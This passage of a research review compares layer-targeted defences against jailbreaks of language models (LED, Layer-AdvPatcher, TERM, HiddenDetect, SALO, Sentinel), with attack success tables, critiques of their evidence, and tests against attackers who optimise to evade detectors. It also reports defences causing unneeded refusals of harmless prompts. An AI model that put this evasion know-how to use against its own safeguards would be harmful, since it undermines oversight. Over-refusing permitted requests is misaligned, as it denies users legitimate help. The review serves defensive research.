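| PAIR | 85.0% | 34.6% | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 58.8% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 13.4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 71.0% | 18.5% | 13.1% |
| Average | 97.0% | 47.6% | 15.8% | 11.3% |

The edited Mistral also refused all plain harmful requests, most of which it had answered before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 7.26 to 7.08. On Llama-2-7B, which was already much harder to attack, LED reduced the success rate of every attack to below 1%.

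SafeDecoding, which does not identify which layers an attack affects, came within five percentage points of LED on average. It reduced helpfulness more, scoring 6.89 on MT-Bench. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models and attacks are from 2024 or earlier.

Zhao and colleagues also varied which layers of Mistral-7B they edited:

| Edited layers | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
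|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 13.4% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 6.78 |

Editing a single early layer provides most of the protection, while editing layer 26 provides little. Zhao and colleagues say this confirms that early layers are crucial to defending against jailbreaks.

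### Does the success confirm the diagnosis?

LED is based on the diagnosis that early layers recognise harmful requests and that jailbreaks corrupt some late layers but not others. But the defence could work for reasons other than the ones that inspired it.

The evidence for the early layers comes from pruning. Each layer has learned to work on the output of the layer before it, so removing layers 4 to 6 gives layer 7 and every later layer input unlike what they received in training. If the model then gives a harmful answer, the deleted layers may have detected harm, or refusal may only be easier to disrupt than fluent writing.

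Pruning early layers can stop a model from understanding a request, but Zhao and colleagues count only harmful answers as successes, not nonsense. A pruned model that gives a harmful answer must still have understood much of the request.

The search may favour early layers because it begins at layer 1 and stops once the model gives a harmful response. If it tries starting points in order, it will mark an early block even when deleting a later one would have worked just as well. Testing every block and reporting the success rate for each would remove this problem.

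The editing results don't depend on pruning, and they only partly match the layers it selected. Pruning didn't select layer 13, yet editing that layer alone cut PAIR's success rate from 85.0% to 19.0%, nearly as far as editing layer 4. So editing can work well even on a layer that the model doesn't normally need for refusals, because training can give a layer a function it didn't have before.

Early edits may also work better for a simpler reason. The edit is trained on plain harmful requests, so it protects against jailbreaks only if they produce similar hidden states at the edited layer. When the paper compared 50 jailbreaks with refused prompts, the states were very similar in the early layers and separated in the late ones. A change learned at layer 4 should therefore carry over to jailbreaks more easily than one learned at layer 26.

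Harmless prompts also looked similar in the early layers, so an edit there should affect them and cause unnecessary refusals. This fits the lower MT-Bench score of 6.64 for editing layers 2 to 9. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The explanation is a conjecture, but it could hold even if the model doesn't recognise harm in the early layers.

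LED uses jailbreaks to identify the late layers but trains them on plain requests. In Llama-2-7B, those layers already ranked a refusal word first for plain harmful requests, according to the refusal scores in the first preprint. Much of the training there must therefore have strengthened refusals already in place. That could make a model more robust whether or not jailbreaks had corrupted those layers.

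The comparison with LoRA is better evidence that the choice of targets matters. LoRA used the same training data but targeted only the final output, and attacks on Mistral succeeded about four times as often as with LED. Restricting LoRA to the safety layers didn't help much, except against GPTFuzzer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LED's advantage comes from aligning several late layers with the refusal rather than just one.

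LED and LoRA also change the weights in different ways, though, and LoRA improved considerably with more training data. A better-controlled comparison would edit the same layers by the same method and vary only the targets. One version could target the last layer alone, and another three layers with low toxic scores, such as middle layers. If the second version worked as well as LED, the benefit would come from training several layers to refuse rather than from repairing the layers an attack had damaged.

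### Editing the late layers directly

The Layer-AdvPatcher defence, by Ouyang and colleagues, edits the toxic layers themselves, which follows more directly from the diagnosis. It measures a layer's toxicity as the total probability the layer gives to a list of affirmative words, such as "sure" and "absolutely", averaged over harmful prompts. Unlike LED's ratio, this score stays low when a layer favours neither answer.

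They then fine-tune the most toxic layer to produce more harmful text and use the modified model to generate training examples. They randomly drop about 10% of the words in each request to make the examples more varied. They then train a pair of late layers in the original model to make the harmful answers less likely. Additional losses train the model to give random harmless text instead and keep its behaviour on normal prompts close to the original.

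Ouyang and colleagues edit later layers than those where they report that toxicity peaks. The reported peak is at layer 28 in Mistral-7B, where they edit layers 29 and 30, and in layers 21 to 24 in Llama-2-7B, where they edit layers 30 and 31. Different ways of numbering layers could explain the gap of one in Mistral, but not the larger gap in Llama.

The table shows a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, where higher is worse, with the attack success rate in brackets:

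| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, edited | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 3.88 (41.4%) | 3.22 (58.7%) | 2.00 (14.4%) | 1.82 (13.5%) |
| PAIR | 4.42 (62.5%) | 3.65 (75.0%) | 1.95 (38.6%) | 1.75 (34.1%) |
| DeepInception | 4.22 (100%) | 4.26 (98.0%) | 3.10 (62.0%) | 3.26 (70.0%) |

In Mistral, the method made GCG and PAIR answers less harmful on average, but both attacks succeeded more often, although the abstract claims that the method reduces both harmfulness and attack success. The random harmless text could be responsible. If an attack counts as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse, an irrelevant answer raises the success rate while lowering the harmfulness score.

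Whatever the reason, the gains are small, as they were when Zhao and colleagues edited only layer 26. The two methods have different training objectives, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of early against late layers. But in both cases, editing near the output had little effect, even though compliance words are easiest to see there. Few layers come after the edited ones to build on a change.

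### Changing a layer's contribution during the answer

A defence can also act on hidden states while the model generates text, without changing any weights. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "target-free" method, which needs neither a refusal direction nor a list of refusal words. The method measures how widely the attention heads of one layer spread their attention, whereas Nikolenko and colleagues measured the entropy of decoded words.

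For one attention head at one token, the normalised entropy is:

H = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p* × log *p*

Here *K* is the number of earlier tokens the head can attend to, and *p* is the share of attention each one receives. *H* is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if the head divides it evenly. TERM averages *H* over the heads and the last part of the prompt to get a baseline. As the model writes, TERM checks at each step whether attention is more spread out than this baseline, and accumulates the evidence in a signal *C* between 0 and 1.

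The signal controls how much the layer contributes to the residual stream:

new state = state before the layer + *ω* × what the layer would add

*ω* = 1 − *β* × *C*, but never below −1

If *β* is 2 and *C* is 0.1, *ω* is 0.8 and the layer works almost normally. If *C* rises to 0.9, *ω* is −0.8, so TERM subtracts most of what the layer would have added.

Dang and colleagues tested this on seven attacks and two sets of harmless but sensitive questions. Some of their results are:

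| Model | Attacks resisted, original | Attacks resisted, TERM | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.6% | 87.0% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 68.4% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% | 79.1% | 2.9% | 7.4% |
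| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 84.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

TERM's results for the first three models are impressive, and the defended models did about as well as the originals on general instructions. TERM helped the larger Qwen3 models much less. In Qwen3-8B, it stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Removing parts of TERM gives some idea of how it works. When Dang and colleagues let TERM weaken but not reverse the layer's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B, the model resisted 41.7% of attacks, barely more than with no defence. When they removed the comparison with the prompt's baseline, the model still resisted 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of harmless questions. Removing the accumulation over time raised refusals of harmless questions to 83.4%.

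So reversing a layer's contribution seems to make the model refuse almost anything, and the entropy signal determines when TERM does this. Kwon's control experiment supports this, since a state from harmless prompts also restored refusals. If many kinds of disruption make a chat model refuse, TERM's success doesn't show that it recovers a refusal the jailbreak left intact. But this doesn't explain why TERM also made the three main models refuse *fewer* harmless questions.

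Dang and colleagues chose layers where attention entropy separates harmful requests from grade-school maths problems. These layers were mostly in the early to middle part of the model, at depths that varied between models. This is a fairly easy test, because harmful requests and maths problems differ in far more than harmfulness. The low refusal rates on sensitive questions are better evidence that the signal is selective.

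### Detecting refusal words in the middle layers

Detectors are a more direct test of whether surviving signals are useful. They leave the model unchanged and block a prompt when its hidden states look suspicious. Latent Guard, for example, uses a harmfulness score at the end of the user's text. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to LED's original observation because it checks whether middle layers decode to refusal words.

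They collect words that a model tends to use in refusals, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add related words that its layers favour for harmful prompts. For a new prompt, they apply the logit lens to every layer at the last prompt position. They then measure how well the resulting word scores align with the refusal list:

*F* = cos(decoded word scores, refusal list)

The refusal list is represented as a vector with a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The detector adds up *F* over the layers where *F* differs more between a few harmful and harmless examples than it does at the last layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that accepts images and text, these are layers 16 to 29.

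Jiang and colleagues tested three such models on two sets of text prompts and two sets with images. The mean AUROC was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL. Using the selected layers made a large difference:

| Layers used in LLaVA | Text attacks | Attacks with text in images | Mixed image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| all except the selected layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| all layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
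| selected layers only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

For attacks that hide the request in an image, the other layers do no better than chance. This is some of the best evidence for the practical side of LED's idea, that refusal words in certain intermediate layers carry useful information about a prompt and that adding the remaining layers only dilutes it.

The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, so they also differ in format. HiddenDetect can exploit this less than a trained classifier can, because it learns from examples only to build its word list and choose layers. But the list mixes refusal with topic. It includes "sorry", but also "criminal", "explicit" and "conspiracy", which a layer might favour because of the prompt's topic.

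Jiang and colleagues also increased the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 10%. LLaVA then refused 47 harmless prompts containing alarming words, up from 33. These layers evidently affect refusals, but showing that the effect is specific to them would require scaling the earlier layers by the same amount.

### Detecting harm before the end of the prompt

HiddenDetect reads only the last prompt position, where an attack has the most opportunity to change the state. Hu and colleagues built their detector, SALO, to read every token because their tracing experiments found a refusal trajectory that starts at the harmful word. An adversarial suffix can't alter the states at the request's own tokens.

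SALO takes the hidden states from about 11 layers (5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Small filters, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, move across this grid of layers and tokens. SALO keeps each filter's highest value anywhere in the prompt and feeds these values to a simple classifier. Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those labelled as jailbreaks.

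They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The table gives the share of each type of prompt it flagged, followed by the share for an ordinary linear probe:

| Prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 99.0% / 99.0% | 99.0% / 98.7% | 98.3% / 93.4% |
| GCG suffix | 88.3% / 82.9% | 96.5% / 71.0% | 85.4% / 64.2% |
| AutoDAN template | 98.8% / 99.2% | 98.8% / 32.0% | 100% / 98.8% |
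| Prefilled answer | 99.4% / 96.5% | 99.4% / 68.1% | 98.8% / 87.3% |

SALO's advantage is large for Mistral, moderate for Llama and small for Qwen. The paper's text reports a lead of up to 75% over the linear probe on GCG with Mistral, but the rates above differ by 25.5 percentage points. A filter that flags only improbable text caught every GCG prompt on all three models but missed most other attacks.

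The prefilled attacks are an easier test of a detector than they appear, because prefilling an answer doesn't change the hidden states of the prompt. A detector that catches the plain request should also catch the attack, as long as it doesn't give too much weight to the answer.

Adding a suffix after the request also leaves the states at the request's tokens unchanged, yet SALO's detection rate in Llama drops from 98.3% to 85.4%. The classifier combines evidence from the whole prompt, so the suffix can lower the final score even though the signal at the request's tokens remains.

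Hu and colleagues tested simpler versions of SALO. When they averaged over the prompt instead of taking the highest value, detection of AutoDAN prompts in Llama fell from 100% to 0%, so the evidence must be concentrated in a few places and diluted by averaging. But filters that covered one layer and one token at a time did nearly as well as the full version, detecting 98.0% of AutoDAN prompts and 80.0% of GCG prompts. Most of SALO's success therefore doesn't depend on following a trajectory across layers and tokens, and reading the states before the end of the prompt may be enough.

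SALO's usefulness also depends on how many harmless prompts it would block. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, SALO would catch 90 jailbreaks and flag 990 harmless prompts. XSTest's questions are deliberately difficult, and Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts. A more informative test would put harmless requests in AutoDAN templates to show whether the request or the template triggers SALO.

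SALO has an acknowledged weakness with encoded requests, which may never start the refusal trajectory. Hu and colleagues recommend decoding such prompts before SALO processes them, but they don't report how often SALO misses them. This weakness is dangerous when a model works out the request only while answering, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the letter puzzle. A defence that monitors the answer is more likely to work in that case. TERM raised resistance to requests in cipher from 0% to between 97% and 100% in its three main models.

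### Combining layers from different depths

Because different attacks may disturb different layers, a detector could combine several layers. Liu, He and colleagues (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026) train a probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer, then select a few layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts well but respond differently to various disguises. Their detector, Sentinel, classifies a prompt from the combined states of these layers, which are 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B.

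Probing one layer may not be enough, because no single-layer probe caught every disguise that Liu and colleagues tested. When they put a misleading introduction before a harmful text, probes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B usually still flagged it, while probes in deeper layers often missed it. Misleading text placed after the harmful text mostly affected probes in the intermediate layers.

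Liu and colleagues interpret this as later layers overriding an earlier recognition of harm. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. In early layers, the state at the last token probably reflects mainly the nearby words. An introduction doesn't change those words, so an early probe's input stays much the same, whether or not the model has detected any harm.

On four sets of harmful and disguised prompts, Sentinel's average accuracy was between 90.5% and 93.7%, depending on the model, even though it was trained only on descriptions of sexual images and of ordinary scenes at home. On a separate set, which Liu and colleagues describe as 5,000 jailbreak prompts, it scored 91.2%, compared with 66.7% for HiddenDetect. With no harmless prompts in the set, that score is only a detection rate, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

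Some of the comparison figures also look wrong. When Qwen3-8B itself judged whether prompts were harmful, its accuracy on one dataset was 85.6% but its AUROC was 0.005. An AUROC that low means harmless prompts almost always scored higher than harmful ones, which suggests a reversed scale. Sentinel's AUROC advantage over this baseline is therefore unreliable.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can optimise against a model's internal signals as well as its output, so a defence that stops existing jailbreaks may fail once an attacker takes it into account. Tests against such attackers therefore matter more than detection rates on fixed collections of prompts.

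| Defence | Test against an informed attacker | Largest model with reported results |
|---|---|---|
| LED | not among its five attacks | 7 billion |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | not among its three attacks | 7 billion |
| TERM | left to future work | 32 billion |
| HiddenDetect | none | about 17 billion (CogVLM, including the parts that process images) |
| SALO | 70 prompts on Qwen2.5-7B | 8 billion |
| Sentinel | one detector-evasion test and a stricter variant | 72 billion, stated in the text |

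Even the standard attacks can be informative about retraining methods such as LED if the tester reruns them on the edited model. A GCG suffix found on the original weights might stop working after almost any edit. Zhao and colleagues do not make clear whether they searched for new suffixes after editing.

SALO still detected most attacks when the attacker tried to lower SALO's score as well as obtain a harmful answer, though detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. The share of harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%, and only one of the 70 prompts both escaped detection and got a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues found that several of the suffixes that evaded SALO had destroyed the meaning of the request.

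They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the refusal signal without erasing the harmful meaning. That conclusion is too strong for a test with 70 prompts and a short search. The test also used only one setting, which prioritised evasion over getting an answer, so it doesn't show how well an attacker would do with a better balance between the two.

Sentinel claims to keep more than 94% accuracy against informed attackers. In its experiment, however, a detector that used only one layer failed every time, and attackers' success rate against the full version rose from 17% to as much as 58%. Combining layers clearly makes evasion harder, but a 58% success rate for attackers is hard to reconcile with the claimed 94% accuracy.

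In the stricter variant, the attacker also had to keep the hidden states close to those of a refused prompt, and every attempt failed. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence of robustness. But a real attacker has no reason to meet this condition, and meeting it makes a harmful answer harder to get.

Few results cover models much larger than 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report accuracy above 90% on Qwen2.5-72B, but their main comparison includes no model above 8 billion. TERM reports more detailed tests on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but the gains were only 6.4 and 4.6 percentage points, and neither test involved an informed attacker.
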